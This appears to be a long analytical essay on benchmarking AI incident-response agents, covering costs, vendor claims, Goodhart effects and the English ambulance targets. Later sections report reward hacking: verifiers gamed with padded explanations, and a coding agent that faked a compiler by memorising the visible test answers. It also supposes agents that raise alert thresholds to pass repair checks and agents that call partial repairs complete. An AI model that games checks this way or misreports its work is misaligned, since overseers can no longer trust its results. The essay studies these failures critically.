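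*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between diagnosis and repair with a benchmark called R2Act. For each of 302 incidents on a demonstration shop, the model must name the fault and choose a repair. The strongest setups identified the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when they correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5% to 62.0% of their repairs were invalid.

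Much of this gap comes from faults in DNS lookups, which caused 96 of the 302 incidents. None of the five models proposed a valid repair for any of these, so they account for 480 of the 755 invalid plans. Plans from the model Qwen, at least, often left out the connection that needed repair. Without the DNS incidents, the best model, GLM, had a valid repair for about 88% of incidents. A company with few DNS faults should therefore expect a smaller gap than in the overall figures.

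Qi and colleagues also carried out Qwen's plans on a live system, where all 146 valid ones restored service. They counted a recovery only if the plan was already on their list of valid repairs, so the result confirms that the listed repairs work but doesn't show whether some of the rejected plans would have worked too.

Simple methods did surprisingly well in the same test. Naive Bayes, a basic statistical classifier, named the right service in only 68% of incidents, compared with 99% for Qwen. But when combined with a fixed table that assigns one repair to each type of fault, it chose a valid repair 46.7% of the time, almost the same as Qwen's 48.3%. When the table was given the correct diagnosis, its repair was valid 59.9% of the time, about the same as GLM's. Runbook, the script that came second in Tian and colleagues' test, uses a similar table. It reverts the latest change when errors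 rise, adds capacity when load rises, and restarts the component for almost anything else. None of the five models in R2Act came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and stronger models may well beat such tables, but buyers should still ask how large the improvement is.

### The latest results

The newest models do much better than those of early 2026, but their scores depend heavily on the test. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which repaired every fault in SREGym-Lite, passed fewer than 60% of their trials in *Incident-Arena*. These are its top five models, averaged over all levels of reasoning effort:

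| Model | Trials passed | 95% confidence interval | Estimated chance of passing a task three times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 43–74% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 39–69% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 30–59% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | 26–53% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 24–52% | 18% |

The intervals are wide because there are only 20 tasks, so the first two could easily swap places on another set. The paper gives the score for GPT-6 Astra's best single setting as 60.0%, 64.3% and 65% in different places. More reasoning made little difference. Among the eight models with five effort settings, the success rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest to 43.8% at the highest, which could be chance.

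The last column matters most to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. An agent that passes a task 80% of the time looks reliable in a demonstration, but it succeeds three times in a row only 51% of the time.

Agents' results also vary widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. On a task where three faults slow down a chat system, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 13 of 15 trials and GPT-6 Astra passed none. On another, with a fault in the software that puts messages in order, GPT-6 Astra passed 14 of 15 and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4. A company would do better to test agents on copies of its own past incidents than to buy the one at the top of the table.

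None of the four main benchmarks tests whether an agent sent to repair a healthy system would leave it alone. AIOpsLab includes two test problems in which the system has no fault, but it scores only whether the agent notices that nothing is wrong. This is a serious gap because false alarms are common in production, and an agent that restarts the system after each one could cause more outages than it fixes.

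Results from real operations are harder to check. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, describes several agents in production use. XiHe assisted with over 3,000 incidents in a year and cut the time needed to find the cause by 25.8%. DualLane ran for more than a year with 7.1% "agent-induced errors". All of these reports come from the organisations that built the agents, and the review found no independent replication. Nobody planted the faults in production, so there is also no reference answer to compare the repair with. A company can still check a repair by watching the service under normal traffic, restarting the repaired component at a quiet hour, and listing everything the agent changed.

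## Measuring what a response costs

A repair check shows whether an agent's repair worked, but not what resources it used. Vendors usually advertise measures of response efficiency, most of which are easy to calculate from tickets and bills. They are also easy to improve without giving customers better service or engineers less work.

### Six measures and their loopholes

| Measure | What it leaves out | A cheap way to improve it |
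|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge an alert | Everything that happens afterwards | Have a program accept every alert on arrival |
| Alerts closed per hour | Whether anyone repaired anything | Close alerts as duplicates |
| Share resolved without a person | Wrong repairs, and problems that would have gone away anyway | Count alerts that clear by themselves |
| Staff hours per incident | Time spent maintaining the agent | Book the time under another heading |
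| Computing cost per incident | Damage from failed repairs | Stop investigations early |
| Actions per incident | What the actions do | Put ten commands in one script |

At the online shop, someone acknowledged the alert after two minutes. If a program had acknowledged it in one second, checkouts would still have started working again at 18:47. Rootly (2025), which sells incident-management software, lists time to acknowledge among the metrics its AI improves, partly through automatic paging. Faster paging is useful if an engineer then starts work sooner, but a shorter time to acknowledge doesn't show that this happened.

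One outage can set off dozens of alerts, so closing duplicates is often sensible. AWS DevOps Agent, an AI operations agent, links suspected duplicates to a main investigation and doesn't automatically investigate them separately. If one of 40 linked alerts comes from an unrelated fault, that fault may go unnoticed. A company that counts linked alerts as closed would still record 40 closures within minutes.

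A drop in alerts is just as ambiguous. Microsoft reports that Ecolab, an early customer of its Azure SRE Agent, went from 30–40 performance alerts a day to under 10. Ecolab may have repaired the underlying problems or removed false alarms, but raising the alert thresholds would have produced the same figure.

The share of alerts resolved without a person needs a baseline. Suppose the shop gets 200 alerts a month, and 120 of them clear on their own within ten minutes. An agent that repairs nothing, and only waits ten minutes and closes every alert that has cleared, will resolve 60% without a person. An agent that reaches 70% has therefore added at most ten percentage points.

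Counting actions is more informative if the company also records their outcomes. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) proposes logging whether a person approved each action and whether it succeeded, failed or had to be reversed. Fewer changes can be a good sign. In *Incident-Arena*, agents that stopped making changes after completing the reference repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. But a target for fewer actions could discourage an agent from running the tests that would reveal a bad repair.

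### Cost per successful repair

A low price per attempt can still mean a high cost per success if most attempts fail. If an attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and a company can repeat attempts independently until one works, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so the average cost per success is $c/p$. In *Incident-Arena*, GPT-6 Astra costs $3.28 per attempt and succeeds 59% of the time, which works out to $5.56 per success. GPT-6 Sol costs $0.81 per attempt and succeeds 39% of the time, or about $2.06 per success.

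By this measure the weaker model is much cheaper. But a failed repair can also prolong an outage or take up an engineer's time. If each failure does damage worth $D$, the formula becomes

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{c + (1-p)\,D}{p}$$

| Damage per failed attempt | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5.56 | $3.70 | $2.06 |
| $5 | $9.03 | $7.96 | $9.78 |
| $20 | $19.46 | $20.74 | $32.95 |
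| $100 | $75 | $89 | $157 |

Sol is the cheapest of the three models when a failure does less than roughly $2.40 of damage, Claude Opus 5.5 is cheapest between $2.40 and $12, and Astra is cheapest above that. Astra becomes cheaper than Sol at about $4. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, $12 pays for about seven minutes, so most companies should probably choose Opus or Astra. It is less clear which of those two is better, because their success rates are close and come from only 20 tasks.

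Assuming that attempts are independent overstates how much retrying helps. Under that assumption, Astra would have a 93% chance of at least one success in three attempts. But it failed all 15 trials on four of the 20 tasks, and trying again is unlikely to help with those. Based on its success rate for each task, Astra would repair only about 74% of the 20 tasks within three attempts. Retrying also requires someone to notice that the first attempt failed, and agents declared most of their partial repairs complete. In production, a second attempt would start from whatever state the first one left behind, whereas every benchmark trial started with a fresh system.

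A vendor could quote a lower cost by averaging only successful attempts. For Astra, that gives $2.66, less than half the true cost per success, because it leaves out the failed attempts, which averaged $4.17.

Token prices are also a poor guide to what a response costs. Grok 4.7 costs $6 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5.1 costs $50, but the average attempt cost $6.27 with Grok and $3.99 with Fable.

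More reasoning raised costs much faster than success rates. Among the eight models with five effort settings, the average attempt cost $1.46 at the lowest setting and $3.38 at the highest, while the success rate rose by 4.6 percentage points. Each additional success therefore cost about $42, though the improvement may not have been real.

These figures cover only the charge for using the model. AWS bills for its agent by the second and charges separately for the log searches and other services the agent uses. Microsoft normally charges both for keeping its agent ready and for the work it does, though it waives the standby charge during a 30-day trial. A company that looks only at the agent's usage charge will underestimate the computing cost. Even so, a few dollars per repair is little compared with the cost of an engineer's time, so the case for an agent depends mostly on how much work it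 saves people.

### What companies report

Several companies have published results from real incidents. AWS reports results from its customers and other parts of Amazon. *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) gives figures from inside Microsoft. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates failures in the systems behind Meta's recommendations and ranking.

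| Where | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ads, nine teams | Mean time to resolution down 33% | Not stated |
| Audible | Median resolution in 8.5 minutes, faster in 81% of cases | "Human-only efforts" |
| Azure App Service | Time to mitigate of 3 minutes | A 40.5-hour average without the agent |
| Meta | Time from detection to mitigation down about 52%, staff effort down about 15% | Incidents without the agent |

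AWS attributes the Amazon Ads result to "pure efficiency gains" and reports that the number of incidents stayed stable. This makes it less likely that the teams recorded more trivial incidents, but the mix could still have changed. The 58% cut in investigation time also makes the result look better than the smaller cut in total resolution time does. If the other stages took as long as before, investigation originally made up about 57% of resolution time, so even an instant diagnosis would have cut the total by at most that much.

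For Audible, AWS doesn't explain how it estimated the time people alone would have taken on the same incidents. Such estimates can be imprecise. At Zenchef, a restaurant software company, an investigation took 20–30 minutes, and AWS estimates that it would have taken one to two hours by hand. AWS calls this a reduction of roughly 75%, but those ranges allow anything from 50% to 83%.

The App Service figures imply that mitigation became 810 times faster. Better diagnosis alone can hardly explain that, and AbdulAziz doesn't say which incidents either figure covers. The three minutes may well come from simple incidents that the agent handles, and the 40.5 hours from a mix that includes very long ones. Microsoft's own total of 50,000 hours saved over 35,000 incidents suggests a much smaller typical benefit, about 1.4 hours per incident, although these are hours of staff time across many services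 and not the length of outages.

Microsoft's larger claim, of 20,000 hours saved every month, may be a mistake. *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (vyomnagrani, 2025) gave 20,000 hours as the total saved up to November 2025. Four months later, *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* (Jain, 2026) gave the same number as the hours saved "every month".

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) also reports that an agent resolved network incidents about 100 times faster than people, but it limits the claim to well-understood types of incident. A company can use a figure like that if it knows what share of its own outage time comes from such incidents.

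Meta's results are the most useful because they include both elapsed time and staff effort. Time to mitigation fell by about half, but the work people did before mitigation fell by only 15%. A company that assumed labour costs fall in line with outage time would overestimate the savings more than threefold. Much of the time saved may have been time when few people were working, such as the wait for the right expert to join. Ghosh and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, so the incidents handled with the agent may have been easier.

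### The lack of independent trials

There seems to be no independent randomised trial of operations agents on live incidents. The closest is probably Google's controlled comparison, which found a 10% cut in time to mitigate, but Google was testing its own tool.

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) studied security incident response teams and found that adopting Microsoft Security Copilot was associated with a 30% lower mean time to resolution. The study used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change at organisations that adopted the tool with the change at others over the same period. This removes trends that affect everyone, but not the effects of other changes adopters made at the same time, such as hiring more analysts. The paper warns against reading the result as proof of cause.

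*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a smaller study in which a team's eight on-call engineers worked for eight weeks without an agent and then eight weeks with one. Since the engineers rotated weekly, each would have been on call about once in each phase, so differences in skill should mostly cancel out. But the agent worked on every incident in the second phase, so any improvement could also have come from a quieter two months. It would have been better to turn the agent on and off in randomly chosen weeks.

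Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* compares an agent with on-call engineers who investigated the same incident in parallel, so differences between incidents don't affect the result. The agent found the cause in eight minutes, 20 minutes before the engineers did. The baseline is fair, but this is a single incident that the vendor chose to publish.

### Checking the agent's work

An engineer who receives an agent's diagnosis has to spend time deciding whether to believe it. Suppose finding a cause takes 30 minutes unaided, reading and checking the agent's report takes five, and the agent is right 45% of the time, the rate at which Meta's agent identified the exact cause. The agent then saves an average of 0.45 × 30 − 5 = 8.5 minutes per incident. If reading and checking takes 15 minutes, using the agent adds an average of 1.5 minutes per incident.

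Engineers lose more time by believing a wrong diagnosis than by checking it. If they accept one in five of the wrong diagnoses and lose 40 minutes each time, the average saving falls from 8.5 minutes to 4.1. If they accept two in five, the saving disappears. The example somewhat understates the agent's value because it treats every inexact answer as worthless, while Meta's agent gave a useful direction in 60% of cases.

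Salter (2026), in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, collected answers on this subject from John Allspaw and Beth Adele Long of Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy that studies how people respond to incidents. Long finds that an AI's "wall of text" takes much more effort to evaluate than a short statement from a colleague, because people know from experience which colleagues to trust. Long also argues that bad AI predictions harm performance more than good ones help it, and prefers to give agents read-only access during incidents.

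Neither of them rejects the technology. Long thinks agents could help engineers recognise patterns and tell an incident commander which expert to call or who has worked too long and needs a break. Their answers are opinions based on experience rather than measurements, but the point about checking follows from simple arithmetic.

Better reports can make checking faster. Engineers using the system in *Log-Insight* (2026) hesitated at first to act on its summaries during serious outages. Its reports therefore list the raw evidence, for example that one server's address appears in 15.3% of the error logs and in none of the logs of successful requests. An engineer can confirm such a number in under 30 seconds, but confirming it doesn't show that the server caused the errors.

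Checking an agent's work takes more staff time when more people are involved. If five people on an incident call each spend five minutes reading the agent's report, that uses 25 minutes of staff time, even though only five minutes have passed. Agents can also duplicate each other's work. Somarouthu describes a shared tracker that keeps the responsible team from getting ten reports when ten agents investigate the same incident.

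Maintaining the agent also takes staff time. Kiro's agent has 107 written playbooks, which engineers review like code, and has received hundreds of corrections. In the study of eight engineers, the team had to respond promptly when the agent requested changes to its instructions. This work probably won't appear in the staff hours for a particular incident, so a company should add it separately.

Asking engineers how much time AI saves them is less reliable than measuring it. Allspaw cites a trial in which programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) adds that the trial had only 16 participants, all experienced and working on their own projects, and that larger studies found that AI sped programmers up. The 19% is also out of date, because the trial used tools from early 2025 and current ones are far better.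 But people may be just as bad at estimating their own time now. Long suggests running a pilot and asking the engineers what they think. Their answers should show whether a tool annoys them but may not give a reliable estimate of the hours it saves.

Hours saved can also understate an agent's value. Kiro's agent once matched every error to the group of servers that had handled the request, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two groups. Somarouthu writes that an engineer could have done this, but not on a weekend night in the middle of an incident. The agent's work exposed a hidden bug but saved no hours, because nobody would otherwise have done it.

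Engineers may find an agent more useful if they can change how it works. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent over a year building an AI assistant inside a security operations centre. The more the analysts shaped its behaviour, the more comfortable they were trusting it, and their productivity improved. The cause could also run the other way, since analysts who already liked the assistant had more reason to adjust it. Their comfort is also only a benefit if the assistant is usually right. USENIX's *AI Agents for Incident Response*, slides from a 2026 conference for reliability engineers, recommends agents for sorting alerts and initial analysis, but warns that people tend to approve AI suggestions without examining them.

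### Losing practice

If an agent handles the routine incidents, engineers get less practice for the hard ones. Elizabeth (2026), in *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, traces this concern to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automating a factory leaves its operators with rare emergencies and few chances to prepare for them. Suppose ten engineers share 100 incidents a year and an agent takes over the easiest 90. Each engineer then handles one hard incident a year instead of ten incidents of mixed difficulty.

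Elizabeth's best evidence comes from medicine. Doctors who look for growths in the bowel found them in 28% of examinations before they started working with AI assistance, and in 22% of examinations without the AI after a period of using it. Finding growths in images is quite different from diagnosing a computer outage, and nobody seems to have measured the same effect in on-call engineers. It would be hard to detect because hard incidents are few and their durations vary so much.

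Companies can replace some of the lost practice with drills, in which engineers repair faults that a colleague has planted. A two-hour drill every quarter would take ten engineers a total of 80 hours a year. If each of the 90 routine incidents used to take an hour of someone's time, the agent saved 90 hours, and the drills would use up 80 of them.

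## What happens when the measure becomes a target

Once people or machines try to raise their scores, a measure can stop reflecting what it was meant to measure. This can happen in several ways, and only some involve cheating. A company that honestly picks the operations agent with the best score will usually find that the agent performs worse than its score suggested. English ambulance services falsified some of their records but still seem to have become faster.

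### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. Selecting for high scores then also selects for anything else that raises them, including luck. If a company compares agents on mean recovery time, the agent with the shortest time will probably be a good one that also happened to get easy incidents.

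Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Suppose a company cuts the computing cost of each investigation from $6 to $3 by removing duplicate log searches, and the diagnoses stay as good as before. A further cut to 10 cents would probably make the diagnoses worse, because the agent could hardly read any logs.

In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal, but improving the measure doesn't advance the goal. Disk failures predicted long in advance may do less harm, because disks that wear out slowly leave time to copy the data. A team told to raise its average lead time could do so by suppressing warnings about sudden failures, but this would save no data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but a model rewarded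 for length may produce longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone manipulates the measure. A vendor that earns a fee for each incident its agent resolves could have the agent open tickets for brief dips that clear by themselves. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this mechanism aside because its models were not powerful enough to use such strategies. By October 2026 *Incident-Arena* was using AI agents to try to game each task before accepting it.

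### Picking the best of twenty agents

Suppose a company tests twenty agents, all with a true mean recovery time of 60 minutes. Each agent handles 100 incidents, and the recovery times have a standard deviation of 100 minutes, so the standard error of each agent's average is 100/√100, or 10 minutes. The averages vary around 60 minutes, and the company buys the agent with the lowest average.

If the errors are roughly normal, the luckiest of twenty beats its true value by 1.87 standard errors on average, or about 19 minutes. The company sees a recovery time of 41 minutes, expects to recover a third faster than with a typical agent, and then gets 60 minutes in use. The illusion grows with the number of agents:

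| Agents compared | How much better the winner looks than it is |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 minutes |
| 5 | 12 minutes |
| 20 | 19 minutes |
| 100 | 25 minutes |

Trying twenty prompts for a single agent and keeping the best one has the same effect. More data helps only slowly. To bring the 19 minutes below 5, the company would need about 1,400 incidents per agent. Testing the winner again on new incidents takes less data and gives a fairer result, because the company didn't choose the agent for its luck on those incidents.

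Selection does help if the agents really differ. Suppose their true means have a standard deviation of 5 minutes and the standard error is still 10. The winner of twenty will look about 21 minutes better than average. The company can estimate the winner's real advantage by multiplying those 21 minutes by the share of the variation that comes from real differences, 5²/(5² + 10²) = 0.2, which gives about 4 minutes. *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to beat because Bayesian statistics provides this correction. The correction only works if the company knows how large the errors are.

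### When selecting harder stops helping

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse selection in general. They write a candidate's score as

$$M = G + \xi$$

where $G$ is its true quality and $\xi$ is the error, which they mostly assume is independent of $G$. Higher is better. They then examine what happens to $G$ as someone keeps only candidates with higher and higher values of $M$.

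If both parts follow normal distributions, with $G$ averaging 0 with a variance of 1 and $\xi$ averaging 0 with a variance of $\varepsilon^2$, the expected quality of a candidate with score $m$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

Expected quality rises in a straight line with the score. The returns still diminish, because very high scores are rare. Among the top candidates, the correlation between score and quality also shrinks slowly towards zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the term "weak Goodhart's law" for cases where pushing the score further becomes useless but does no harm.

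The result is different if quality has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, which makes enormous errors much more common. As selection for high scores gets stronger, expected quality rises at first, then falls back to where it would be with no selection. In this strong form of Goodhart's law, pushing the score higher eventually does harm because the highest scores come from enormous errors, which bad candidates are as likely to have as good ones.

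A simple example shows the same rise and fall. Suppose a company tests 1,000 configurations of an agent. Their true mean recovery times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The company measures 990 of them perfectly, but a recording fault makes the other ten appear to recover instantly, regardless of their true recovery times.

| Configurations kept | True improvement over the average |
|---|---|
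| Best 500 | 8 minutes |
| Best 100 | 16 minutes |
| Best 50 | 17 minutes |
| Best 20 | 13 minutes |
| Best 10 | 0 minutes |

The "best" ten are the ten with faulty records, so the company might as well have chosen them at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with heavy-tailed errors, selection may start to backfire when the fraction of candidates kept falls below about $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is about half of the candidates. Picking the best of twenty would need a correlation of 0.999. This isn't a general rule, because with normal errors, selecting harder never lowers expected quality, and if quality has a heavier tail than the error, the score works best among the highest-scoring candidates.

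### What carries over to incident durations

Heavy-tailed incident durations don't necessarily make ranking agents on recovery time backfire, because $\xi$ is the error in an agent's score, not the length of an incident. An average over hundreds of incidents is usually much closer to a normal distribution than the individual durations are. The direction of the tail also matters, because a very long incident makes an agent look worse, while good luck can't push its average below zero. If luck affected all agents alike, it would waste the company's effort but would be unlikely to make hard selection harmful.

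But luck may not affect all agents alike. Ranking agents on a short trial favours those whose failures are rare but severe. Suppose agent A repairs every incident in 30 minutes, while agent B takes 10 minutes in 99% of cases and 50 hours in the other 1%, for a mean of about 40 minutes. In a trial of 20 incidents, there is an 82% chance that B has no 50-hour repair and appears three times as fast as A.

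In this example the error depends on the agent, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main results don't apply. They prove that without independence the damage can be unlimited, even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption of independence. In one of its examples, quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the tail alone isn't enough to predict the damage.

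Heavy tails are a more direct problem when the score is time saved. If a vendor estimates that one incident would have taken people 100 hours, that incident counts as much as 100 incidents that each save an hour. Overestimates raise the score, and the estimates have no upper limit.

Agents can also change the conditions they work in. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user. Its score underestimated how much the recommendations would change the user's tastes, but still correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Out of 100,000 settings, the one with the best score had a true value of 986, while the highest true value among them was 56,539. They present this result as suggestive, not as evidence about real systems. An operations agent could cause a similar problem if its quick fixes made later failures more likely, because a test on past incidents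 would not include those failures.

### The eight-minute ambulance target

The British governments set a target for ambulances to reach 75% of possibly life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compares their results. From 2002, England included the target in published star ratings of its ambulance trusts, the public bodies that run the service. Chief executives of trusts rated zero stars risked losing their jobs. Wales had the same target but no star ratings.

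In the year before the star ratings, 3 of England's 32 trusts met the target. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 did. The Welsh service stayed below 60%, and the Welsh government lowered the target to 65% and then to 60%. English ambulances hardly increased the share of less urgent calls they reached within eight minutes, which didn't count towards the ratings.

Some of the reported improvement in England was false. Inspectors found that staff at about a third of trusts had "corrected" response times, mostly by recording slightly late arrivals as on time. They estimated that these changes had raised a trust's reported performance by at most 6%, while reported performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin therefore conclude that most of the improvement was real.

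The 6% covers only the rewritten times, though. Trusts differed fivefold in the share of calls they classed as life-threatening, and some started the clock late. These practices can't explain a rise if they stayed the same from year to year, but a gradual shift in them could. Staff at many trusts alleged that colleagues chose the category according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, but inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

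The practice continued after it was exposed. A 2006 audit found that six of the 31 trusts still recorded response times inaccurately. In Wiltshire, which the earlier inspection had identified as one of the worst offenders, control room staff changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

Faster arrivals also don't guarantee that more patients survive. Bevan and Hamblin cite a Scottish study of cardiac arrests in which 6% of patients reached within 14 minutes survived. The study estimated that reaching them within eight or five minutes would raise survival to between 8% and 10%. The star ratings didn't include survival, so they couldn't be used to check whether this happened. Ambulance staff complained that saving a patient counted as a failure if they arrived after eight minutes and one second. The National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance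 services* reports that the focus on speed led trusts to send several vehicles to the same incident, which caused millions of unnecessary journeys. England later gave call handlers more time to assess calls that were unlikely to be life-threatening, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*.

### Testing for crowding at a limit

The inspectors detected the rewritten times from the distribution of the records. The number of calls normally declines fairly smoothly as response time increases. If staff change 8:20 to 7:59, too many calls appear just under eight minutes and too few just over. The inspectors tested for this in three steps:

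1. Count the calls at each response time from 7:01 to 8:00, and fit a line to the counts.
2. Extend the line to predict how many calls should fall between 8:01 and 9:00.
3. Compare the prediction with the actual number, and treat a result outside the 95% prediction interval as suspicious.

Suppose a trust has 100, 98, 96, 94, 92 and 90 calls in the six ten-second intervals before the limit. If that decline continued, there would be 498 calls in the next minute. If the records contain only 350, almost 150 are missing.

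One weakness of this test is that the rewritten calls end up in the minute used to draw the line. Economists avoid this problem with "bunching" methods. They leave out the times just below and just above the limit, fit a curve to the rest, and check whether the surplus below the limit matches the shortfall above it.

A company with a one-hour recovery target can run the same test, but it needs enough incidents near the limit. If it expects ten incidents between 60 and 70 minutes and finds three, the probability of finding three or fewer by chance is about 1%. If it expects four and finds one, the probability of finding one or fewer is about 9%, so the shortfall is weak evidence.

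Crowding can also have innocent causes. At one ambulance trust, the records had a spike at every whole minute because staff had rounded the times they entered by hand. Engineers may work faster as a deadline approaches, which causes crowding but has a real benefit. To find the cause, the company can compare the recorded end of each incident with the last failed request in the server logs.

### The four-hour limit in emergency departments

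English hospitals also had to treat emergency patients within four hours of arrival. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used bunching methods to estimate that the policy shortened affected patients' time in the emergency department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital, and mortality fell by 14%.

The fall in deaths is stronger evidence of a real benefit than the ambulance figures, because the target didn't include deaths and a hospital can't easily falsify them. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye write on VoxEU that mortality fell further among groups of patients with larger cuts in waiting, but not among those with larger increases in admissions. They caution that this doesn't prove shorter waits caused the fall. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports a separate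 study of over five million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours after arrival.

The four-hour limit led to gaming as well. Bevan and Hamblin mention hospitals that kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could see them in time. The delay didn't count against the hospital, but it kept ambulances from answering other calls.

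A company that finds altered recovery times may therefore still have improved its service, so it has to estimate how much of the reported improvement is real, as the ambulance inspectors tried to do. The real share probably depends on whether it's easier to improve the service or to alter the records. Ambulance managers had honest ways to meet the target, such as buying vehicles and changing shifts to match demand. A team that has no practical way to recover faster can only meet its target by changing the records.

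### Training AI systems on a score

AI systems can try far more ways of raising a score than people can. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes three methods of optimising a language model against a score: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising its prompts. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. A model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier (a program or another model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

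It is usually hard to tell how far such a score has drifted from the real goal. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where they could calculate the right answer exactly. Their models explained the decisions of access policies, which are rules that allow or block requests to a computer system. A program worked out which facts determined each decision, so the researchers could compare the verifier's score with the explanation's true quality throughout training, both on scales with a maximum of 1.

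| What the verifier rewarded | Its score after training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right reasons | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Enough reasons to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| No relevant reason left out | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| The right decision, whatever the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The true score before training was 0.731. With the verifier that rewarded giving sufficient reasons, the model learned to pad its explanations, for example by citing eight facts when only three mattered. Extra facts never make a sufficient list insufficient, so the verifier didn't penalize padding. Rewarding only the decision gave nearly every attempt full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

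Arunkumar and colleagues used small models. The verifier that rewarded giving enough reasons did damage in all ten repeat runs, but the amount varied widely. They also found that testing the verifier alone, before any training, to see how often it prefers the worse of two explanations helps predict the type of problem. The verifier that rewarded giving enough reasons preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time, and the one that rewarded only the decision did no better than chance.

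*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that training is robust to erroneous rewards. But it doesn't examine which errors lead to which results, and the type of error seems to matter a lot. Arunkumar and colleagues found that random errors mostly weakened the training signal. Suppose an operations agent's real repairs succeed in 40% of attempts. If the repair check gives the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, attempted repairs pass 42% of the time and doing nothing passes 10%, so training still favours repairs. If the check accepts a raised alert threshold as a repair, raising the threshold always passes, so training favours that instead.

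Reward hacking can also grow as training continues. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using an AI verifier to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of newly credited criteria for which three stronger AI judges all rejected the credit.

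| Verifier used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On a separate medical benchmark, the model with the weak verifier peaked after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Its training score didn't show the decline. A stronger verifier prevented this, but it couldn't make up for a bad list of criteria. AI judges that saw the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges that didn't see them preferred the original. The criteria mainly rewarded completeness, and the trained model's answers had become less accurate and less concise.

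Developers often limit such damage by penalising a model for drifting far from its original behaviour. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that the effect of an imperfect score grows exponentially as this penalty weakens.

An AI system can also overfit a score without any change to its weights. For *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see the tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but they often scored much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps. Giving the agents more steps to improve their code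 didn't reliably close the gap, and in several cases widened it.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. That is probably too broad, since an ordinary bug can also make a program fail a hidden test. But some cases were blatant. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

Exploits may be easier to find when developers optimise a model's prompt rather than its weights, because people can read the prompt. A reviewer would notice a prompt instruction to raise alert thresholds, which nobody could find by looking through the weights. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) measures how often the prompt or the model's written reasoning states the exploit.

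### Agents trained to repair services

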